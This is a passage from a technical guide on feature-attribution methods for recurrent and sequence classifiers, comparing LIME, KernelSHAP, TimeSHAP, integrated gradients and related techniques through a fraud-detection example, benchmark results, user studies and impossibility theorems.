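LIME's default coefficients for this log add up to 0.97. With equal weights on all eight masks, LIME also gives 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, but only because the events interact in pairs. If three events added 0.6 only when all three were present, KernelSHAP would give each event 0.2. Equally weighted LIME would give each 0.15, which leaves a quarter of the 0.6 unassigned.

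Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. They add up to the score being explained, assign zero to absent features, and are consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution doesn't fall. With its usual kernel, LIME can produce attributions that don't add up to the score or aren't consistent.

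However, the proof takes the filler as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on how the masked input is scored, so a misleading replacement produces misleading Shapley values that still add up exactly. Like LIME with an unlimited kernel width, KernelSHAP can't show whether the prediction requires both the enrollment and the transaction or whether either one is enough.

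KernelSHAP is also less local than LIME. Its kernel is symmetric, so it gives a log with only one event left the same weight as a log with only one event missing. For a log of 139 events, LIME's default text kernel gives the nearly empty log about a thousandth of the weight of the nearly complete one. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that this difference substantially changes how credit for non-linear effects is divided. With a recurrent classifier, KernelSHAP also relies heavily on sequences made almost entirely of filler, which are least like the training data.

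### TimeSHAP and the merging of old events

TimeSHAP applies KernelSHAP to a whole sequence. It treats the sequence as a table with one row per feature and one column per event, and uses a second table of the same size to hold the training averages. To explain events, it replaces whole columns with those from the second table, and to explain features, it replaces whole rows. Grouping unimportant cells reduces the number of units to explain. In an example from Bento and colleagues with 60 events of ten features each, two important events and three important features leave 13 units instead of 600 cells.

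Long logs need one more step. TimeSHAP splits the log into an old part and a recent part, beginning just before the last event and moving the split backwards. At each split, it computes the Shapley value of the old part from four scores:

w = ½ · [(score with both − score with recent only) + (score with old only − score with neither)]

The search stops as soon as w is smaller than a chosen tolerance, and everything before that point becomes a single unit. Two of the four scores are the same at every split, so the search needs about two classifier calls per event.

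Bento and colleagues tested this at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, on the account-takeover model described earlier. The model has an embedding layer for categories, a GRU layer and a small classifier. The dataset contained about 20 million events. On the test set, the model caught 79.9% of the fraud at a false positive rate of 0.89%. The table shows how merging affected 1,000 flagged logs, with up to 32,000 masks per explanation. The last row is the standard deviation of the attributions over ten runs, divided by their mean.

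| Tolerance | No merging | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of units | 138.5 | 33 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Largest number of units | 2,187 | 2,171 | 1,132 | 1,130 | 879 |
| Logs short enough to try every mask | 10.0% | 27.3% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Relative standard deviation | 1.71 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

They chose 0.025, but even at that value the typical variation between runs was about as large as the attributions. Events with attributions near zero inflate the ratio of variation to attribution size, and merging removes many such events, so the improvement for the important events may be smaller than the table suggests.

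Grouping old events suits recurrent models because most of them carry little information forward from the distant past. It also reduces computation if the network reads only forwards and its hidden state is accessible. The merged block is either all real or all filler, so it can leave the network in only two states. One can compute both states once, then start each copy from the matching state and process only the recent events. For the median log, this takes about 13 steps instead of 139.

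Merging old events can hide a distant cause even when switching off the whole block hardly changes the score. Suppose an old password change adds 0.30 to the fraud score and a long run of ordinary logins since then subtracts 0.29. Together they change the score by only 0.01, so TimeSHAP merges them and stops before reaching the split that would separate them. The remedy is to continue the search to the start of the log and plot w, as Bento and colleagues did for two example logs. If w rises again further back, the old events need their own units. In at least one flagged log, TimeSHAP still had 1,130 units at the chosen tolerance, so it isn't safe to assume a short memory. Sahatova and colleagues mention another grouping, from work on recommendation systems, in which events close together in time form a session.

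The explanations at Feedzai matched what fraud analysts already knew. In a log of 47 events with a score of 0.57, the current transaction received 0.36 and another transaction four events earlier received 0.17, while the three logins between them received almost nothing. A single cell, the unusually high amount of the current transaction, accounted for 0.21. Across all flagged logs, the type of transaction mattered most, but the client's age ranked about as high as the type of event. A later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. Two features had an attribution of exactly zero everywhere, and their values never varied.

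Agreement with analysts shows only that an explanation is plausible. The findings about age and the constant features are stronger evidence, because Bento and colleagues could check them without TimeSHAP. They didn't compare TimeSHAP with LIME or any other explainer.

### Methods that use gradients or internals

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fades the input in from a baseline x′ and adds up the gradients along the way:

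IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough. If one could fade in the events of the three-event log, the slope for the enrollment at stage α would be 0.5α. Its average is 0.25, which equals the enrollment's Shapley value. But integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

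The main weakness of integrated gradients is the baseline. According to *TIMING* (2025), work on time series typically uses a baseline of zero, so a reading of zero always gets an attribution of zero, however much the classifier relies on it. The path from a zero baseline also consists of scaled-down copies of the whole series, so the network is never run on the series with one segment missing. With words and events, the points along the path are mixtures that don't occur in real data, such as half an enrollment.

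Segment-level integrated gradients adds up these values within each segment. *InteDisUX*, a method Tran, Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, starts with short equal segments and repeatedly merges neighbours. At each step, it chooses the merge that makes adjacent segments most different in shape, provided that the merge doesn't lower a faithfulness score. This score, like Skandali's test, is based on the change in probability when the top segment is reversed. The method's weakness is that it is later evaluated with the same score, which it has already partly optimized. Merging also makes segments longer, which by itself tends to raise such a score.

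Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. It takes one forward and one backward pass. An LSTM complicates this because it multiplies signals by gates. Arras and colleagues recommend giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, since rules that split it between them did little better than random on a sentiment task. Relevance also passes back through the forget gates, so if every gate is 0.9, a step 20 positions back keeps only 12% of its share.

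This rule misses events that act through a gate. Arras and colleagues trained a simplified LSTM to predict the reward in a game where coins count only after the player picks up a moneybag. The network used the moneybag to open the gate of its coin counter, and the recommended rule gave the moneybag no relevance. Rules that share relevance with the gates did assign some to the moneybag. The recommended rule could likewise give no relevance to an enrollment that makes a fraud model attend to later transactions, whereas an explainer that removes events should detect it. The nearly perfect results on addition and subtraction described earlier also came from LSTMs with a single memory cell and got worse with more cells. Sundararajan and colleagues note that two networks with identical outputs can receive different relevance scores.

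Learned-mask methods use gradient descent to fit one mask to each input instead of sampling random masks. Each reading gets a value m between 0 and 1, and the classifier receives m times the reading plus 1 − m times a replacement. Dynamask, the first version for time series, looks for the mask that keeps as little as possible while preserving the prediction, and uses a local average or a blur as the replacement. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, trains a small GRU to supply the replacement along with the mask, because a blur can destroy a regular pattern that doesn't matter. The main weakness, which Enguehard acknowledges, is that a mask shows that a reading matters but not whether it counts for or against the class. The mask may also drop one of two readings that carry the same evidence, because it is optimized to keep as little as possible.

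### Comparisons that include LIME

In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) explained convolutional networks that use a user's history to predict whether the user will keep watching a short video, or which film comes next. To keep masked inputs from being off-distribution, they tested the attributions on a second network, trained with 5% of the steps set to zero. They masked 5% of the steps at a time and correlated the attributions with the resulting probabilities, with −1 being a perfect score.

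| Method | Videos, 100 steps | Videos, 1,000 steps | Films, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| Random | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

LIME did well on films but poorly on long video histories, where each of the 1,000 steps was a separate unit. The test assumes that the second network relies on the same steps as the first. None of the networks was recurrent.

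*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explainers on three prediction tasks and three models: StageNet, which is a recurrent network for hospital records, a version of StageNet with added attention, and a transformer. Integrated gradients beat LIME in all nine combinations of model and task, KernelSHAP beat it in seven, and random attributions beat it in three. However, LIME used only 200 perturbed copies of the input per explanation, compared with the text explainer's default of 5,000.

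Fan and colleagues also estimated that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in one task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with KernelSHAP, and they call both infeasible. Both are still fast enough for explaining a single alert, since these totals work out to under two seconds per patient for LIME and about eight for KernelSHAP. But raising LIME from 200 to 5,000 copies would multiply its time by about 25, to some 1,600 hours, so the objection holds for whole populations. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME even when LIME used only 200 copies.

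The results in *TimeSliver* (2026) are less clear. In one of its tests, integrated gradients scored 0.16 and LIME 0.05 on brain recordings, while on audio they scored −0.12 and −0.10. The spread around each score was between 0.10 and 0.27, so the two methods are effectively tied on audio.

Tran and colleagues compared InteDisUX with three versions of LIME for time series, averaging results over five networks, one of which combined an LSTM with a convolutional network. InteDisUX scored higher on faithfulness on all 12 datasets, but it also uses that score to guide how it merges segments. A fairer comparison kept LIMESegment's segments and replaced only its attributions with integrated gradients. This raised faithfulness on 11 datasets but improved robustness to noise on only five.

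Another objection to LIMESegment is that its 100 copies contain only eight different inputs when there are three segments. This objection is weak, because three segments can be masked in only eight ways, and with a fixed replacement those eight inputs contain everything LIME could learn.

Enguehard tested LIME on ordinary GRUs. On artificial series in which the relevant readings were known, LIME had the best precision of ten methods, at 0.93, but a recall of only 0.44, against 0.76 for Dynamask and 0.78 for Enguehard's own method. Most readings that LIME rated highly were relevant, but it gave many other relevant readings low ratings. Enguehard also used a GRU that predicts deaths in intensive care, replacing the 20% of the data that each method rated highest and measuring the GRU's accuracy afterwards. A lower accuracy indicates a better explanation. With zeros as the replacement, accuracy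 was 0.983 for LIME, 0.972 for integrated gradients and 0.943 for Enguehard's method. LIME had the worst result whether zeros or averages replaced the data.

These comparisons favour integrated gradients over LIME when gradients are available and each reading or step is its own unit. They provide much weaker evidence about LIME with 10 to 20 segments and enough copies for stable results, because none of the tests on a purely recurrent network used that setup.

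### Regression on masks for language models

Researchers now use the same regression to find which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, with each sentence as a unit, up to 1,000 altered prompts and a weighted Lasso. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, masks single words and measures how much the distribution of answers shifts. Because every altered prompt requires a call to a large model, much of the work tries to reduce the number of calls. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses earlier responses to choose new masks, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are needed to estimate the effect of removing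 each passage. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids repeated calls to a closed model by having a smaller open model score the closed model's answer, although the attributions then describe how the prompt affects the smaller model.

### Which method to use

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one explanation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | scores | often 5,000 scored copies | none on the total |
| KernelSHAP | scores | every mask for exact values, otherwise a sample | adds up to f(all) − f(none) |
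| TimeSHAP | scores | about two calls per event, then up to 32,000 masks at Feedzai | same as KernelSHAP |
| Integrated gradients, by reading or segment | gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations, plus any merging | adds up to F(x) − F(x′) |
| Relevance propagation | weights and activations | one forward and one backward pass | conserves relevance, apart from small losses |
| Learned masks | gradients | a separate optimization for each input | none |

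- **Only scores are available, and there are at most about 12 units.** Score every mask. Twelve units have 4,096 masks, fewer than LIME's default number of copies, and the same scores give exact Shapley values, LIME coefficients at any kernel width and the interaction of any pair.
- **Only scores are available, and the log is long.** Merge old events as TimeSHAP does, with the search continued to the start of the log, and then run LIME or KernelSHAP on the remaining units. KernelSHAP suits the question of how to divide the score among events. LIME with a narrow kernel, or simply removing each event, suits the question of what would have happened without one of them.
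- **Gradients are available, and the inputs are measurements.** Start with integrated gradients, add up the values by segment, and repeat with a second baseline.
- **Every prediction needs an explanation at once.** Relevance propagation is the cheapest choice for an LSTM. On a sample of inputs, remove the events that it rates near zero, to find any that act through the gates.
- **Two methods disagree about a unit.** Replace that unit with a realistic alternative and run the classifier again, both with and without the units most likely to duplicate its evidence.

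## Reading an explanation and showing it to others

Suppose LIME's explanation of the three-event log has passed its tests, and an analyst has to tell a colleague what it means. The fraud score is 0.80, and the attributions are 0.385 for the enrollment, 0.204 for the login and 0.385 for the transaction. The analyst could accurately say, "With an average event as the filler and a kernel width of 0.25, keeping the enrollment raised the classifier's fraud score by about 0.39 on average, across copies similar to this log." The statement has to include the filler and the width because changing either would give a different number.

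The attribution describes the classifier, so it does not show that the enrollment led to a theft. Another classifier could reach the same score from other evidence. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models whose predictions agree and reports that their attributions can still differ. For example, if two sensors always give the same reading, one model can rely on the first and another on the second, and their predictions will be identical.

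An attribution also doesn't show what would change the decision. Suppose the bank blocks every account that scores above 0.25. Subtracting the coefficients of the enrollment and the transaction from the surrogate's 0.76 gives −0.01, which suggests that the bank wouldn't block the account without those two steps. But the classifier gives the copy without them a score of 0.30, so the bank would still block the account. To find out whether a change would alter the decision, the analyst should make that change and run the classifier again.

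The enrollment's coefficient also doesn't apply to other logs. In a log with no transaction, the enrollment has no effect on this classifier's score. It is also wrong to say that the enrollment supplied 48% of the score, because the three coefficients add up to 0.97, which is more than the whole score. For colleagues who don't know the method, two real scores, 0.80 with the enrollment and 0.30 without it, are often clearer than a coefficient.

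### The first experiments with people

The original LIME paper tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one version of their newsgroup classifier on the original messages and another on a copy without many of the misleading words, such as those in message headers. The first version was more accurate on test messages from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%), but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity (57.3% against 69.0%).

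Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared six-word explanations from both versions for up to six documents. Most chose the cleaned version. But every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone.

In a second experiment, workers marked words that the worse version should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words and showed the results to new workers, for three rounds in all. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and the three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work.

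The best-known experiment used photographs of huskies and wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No group saw the predictions twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. The experiment also didn't test whether LIME would make people distrust a good classifier.

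### Later studies

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Thirty-two undergraduates made predictions before and after seeing explanations. In one version, the students studied explained examples and then predicted the output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its explanation and predicted the output for an altered version of that input. The model was right on half the inputs, so students couldn't do well by guessing the true label.

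The text model was a bidirectional LSTM that judged sentences from film reviews. The other model predicted income from a table of personal data.

| Model | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM for film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Network for income | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |

LIME helped with the table but had no detectable effect with the LSTM. The interval for the LSTM is wide, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

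One of the failures shows why removing words may not be enough. The LSTM rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events" as positive. Hase and Bansal changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the rating became negative. LIME's explanation of the original gave all three changed words weights below 0.04, while the intercept was 0.91. A reader would therefore expect the rating to stay positive. LIME had measured only the effect of removing words, not the effect of adding "devoid".

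The students gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods for both models, but their ratings didn't predict whether they would get the answer right. Asking users whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it helps them. A language model could replace the students, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model can bypass the explanation and work out the answer by other means.

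Two studies tested LIME with the same three professional fraud analysts. Jesus and colleagues had the analysts review online purchases with the help of LIME or one of two other explainers (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021). Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study under more realistic conditions (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022).

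| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Possible decisions | accept or reject | accept, reject or escalate |
| Main measure | accuracy | revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Sham explanations as a control | no | yes, random and irrelevant ones |
| Result | explanations improved accuracy | no evidence that explanations helped |

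The change of measure matters because accuracy treats a wrongly blocked $1,000 order the same as a $10 one. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), a simulated follow-up, suggests one reason LIME might not help. LIME's explanations repeated the same feature more often than the other two explainers' did, and a feature that appears in nearly every explanation can't distinguish fraud from legitimate purchases. These studies used a random forest as the fraud model, so they don't directly test LIME on a recurrent network.

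The early and later results are compatible. Anyone who sees snow or message headers in an explanation can tell that the classifier is relying on bad evidence. The fraud analysts were judging the cases that a working model was least sure about, and the features they saw were plausible. LIME is therefore easier to justify for finding faults in a classifier than for helping someone decide a single case. A team that wants to attach explanations to alerts should first compare analysts who see them with analysts who see only the score.

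### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what an attribution reveals about how a model responds to small changes in its input. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on a baseline. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

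Suppose two classifiers use only a patient's temperature, and both give a score of 0.8 at 38.5 °C and 0.3 at a baseline of 37 °C. The first classifier's score keeps rising above 38.5 °C, while the second's peaks at 38 °C and is falling at 38.5 °C. Any complete method attributes 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to the temperature in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the attribution whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the score.

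The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input. The sensitivity is how often they recognize one behaviour, and the specificity is how often they recognize the other, each in the worst case over all the models allowed. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. The theorem requires that the models can take any shape built from straight pieces away from the input, whatever they do near it. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can do this. LSTMs use smooth functions and can only approximate such shapes, but the warning still applies to them in practice.

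This is a worst-case result, so an attribution may still be a good guide for a particular model. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that errors can be common even for very simple curves. For curves of the form ax^n − x with a random value of a, and for suitable baselines, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

The theorem doesn't apply to LIME because LIME isn't complete, as the total of 0.97 for the three-event log shows. But LIME with masks would fail the temperature example too. With 37 °C as the filler, every copy has a temperature of either 38.5 °C or 37 °C, so both classifiers get a coefficient of 0.5. This failure matters most for sensor readings, where people ask what a slightly higher value would do. For words and events, people more often ask whether the prediction depends on the item being there at all, and a narrow kernel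 works well for that question.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested a version of LIME that adds small random noise to the values instead of masking them. On five tabular datasets, it sometimes did much better than guessing, while SHAP and integrated gradients nearly always did about as well as guessing. On three image datasets, where each pixel was a feature, no method did much better than guessing. These results support using LIME with noise for questions about small changes, but they don't apply to LIME with masks.

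They recommend querying the model directly. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether raising a reading by up to 0.05 can change the score by 0.01. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is assumed to change by no more than the reading does. By their formula, testing five random values in that range would reveal such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 calls to the model, so this approach works best for a specific question about one or two readings.

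Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions the model could otherwise have. They proved that gradients are uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model can be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative when the models are simple enough, for example trees of limited depth. They describe LIME as a variant of the gradient, but LIME with masks compares inputs that are far apart, so their proof doesn't directly cover it. They suggest adding information about how stable the model or the explanation is. An analyst can supply this by repeating LIME on slightly noisy copies of the recording.

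*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features can't represent some functions of a group of correlated features, even very simple ones, but an attribution to the whole group can. Grouping the enrollment and the transaction into one unit worked in the same way.

### When explainers disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had seen explainers disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six explainers on several models, including an LSTM that sorts news stories by topic. For the top 11 words, rank agreement between explainers was mostly below 0.1.

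The explainers agree more than that figure suggests, because rank agreement counts only the words that both put in exactly the same position. If one ranks five words A, B, C, D, E and the other F, A, B, C, D, they share four words but their rank agreement is zero. Over all the words, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was moderate, at 0.4 to 0.6, while KernelSHAP's was only 0.2 to 0.4.

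On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top regions. Both methods switched the same regions on and off, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement across methods as a sign that a finding isn't an artifact of one technique, but notes that agreement doesn't prove the model learned a correct or causal relationship.

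Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations. The participants often chose by the method's reputation or by how well the result matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, only two said they would measure which explanation was more faithful. Intuition is a poor guide if the purpose is to find out whether the model relies on something unexpected.

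A better way to deal with a disagreement is to look for its cause:

1. Repeat each method with new random seeds. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping numerical values into five or more bins changed LIME's attributions no more than a rerun with the same settings did. Someone who compared two single runs couldn't have told the effect from noise.
2. Give both methods the same units, filler and output, so that one doesn't explain a probability while the other explains a raw class score.
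3. Check what each number measures. LIME and KernelSHAP average over different copies, so they can give the enrollment different values and both be correct.
4. If the methods still disagree, test the unit directly, as described in the previous section.

Averaging the two explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the result would no longer answer either method's question.

### From single explanations to a pattern

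A single explanation can't show how a classifier behaves in general, and nobody has time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed submodular pick, which selects a few explanations that together cover the most important features. It arranges the explanations in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j is

I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|)

where the sum runs over all inputs i. The method first picks the input whose features have the largest total importance. It then repeatedly adds the input that contributes the most importance from features not yet covered.

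The table applies this to three invented logs, with an analyst who has time to read two.

| | Password change | New device | Large amount | Foreign login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Log 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Log 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Logs 1 and 2 each cover an importance of 1.6, and log 3 covers 1.1. Log 2 adds nothing new after log 1, so the second choice is log 3. This step-by-step selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In the newsgroup experiments, people chose the better classifier more often when submodular pick selected the documents than when the selection was random.

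The method ignores the sign of each attribution, so a feature that raises some scores and lowers others simply looks important. Separate columns for positive and negative attributions solve this. Any nonzero coefficient counts as covering its feature, even if it is only noise. An analyst can avoid this by first setting to zero every coefficient smaller than its variation between runs.

A column has to mean the same thing in every row, so it can represent a word or an event type but not a position in a sequence. If a password change is the 12th event in one log and the 80th in another, columns for positions would split it into two unrelated features and combine it with whatever event is 12th in other logs. Columns for event types can also include some context, such as "password change less than an hour before a transaction". This is useful with a recurrent classifier because the same event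 can have different effects at different points in a sequence.

Sensor recordings have no ready-made types, so *L2GTX* uses clusters of similar rises, falls, peaks and troughs as the columns and applies the same selection method. On spectra of coffee beans, it found that an LSTM-FCN and a purely convolutional network both relied on the region between steps 210 and 240. High peaks there counted most for Robusta, while lower peaks and troughs counted for Arabica. But the clusters depend partly on when an event happens, so identical rises at steps 20 and 80 may end up in different columns. If a pattern can occur anywhere in the recording, the analyst should leave time out of the clustering or measure it from a landmark, such as the start of a heartbeat.

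### What to report

Readers need the settings to interpret the attributions, and they need the test results to judge them. A good fit can't replace either, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* shows: LIME's R² stayed almost constant even when different versions of the data gave different attributions. The table shows what a report on the three-event log could contain.

| Item | Entry |
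|---|---|
| Output explained | probability of fraud, 0.80 |
| Software | own code, with its version |
| Units | three single events |
| Replacement | an average event; the score with all three replaced is 0.10 |
| Kernel | cosine distance, width ν = 0.25 |
| Samples | all eight masks, once each |
| Seeds | none needed, because every mask is included; otherwise the number of runs and the standard deviation of each coefficient |
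| Fit | weighted R² of 0.84; with random masks, also R² on fresh ones |
| Tests | removing the enrollment alone lowers the score to 0.30; the enrollment and the transaction have an interaction of 0.50 |
| Not tested | a second replacement; the order of the events |
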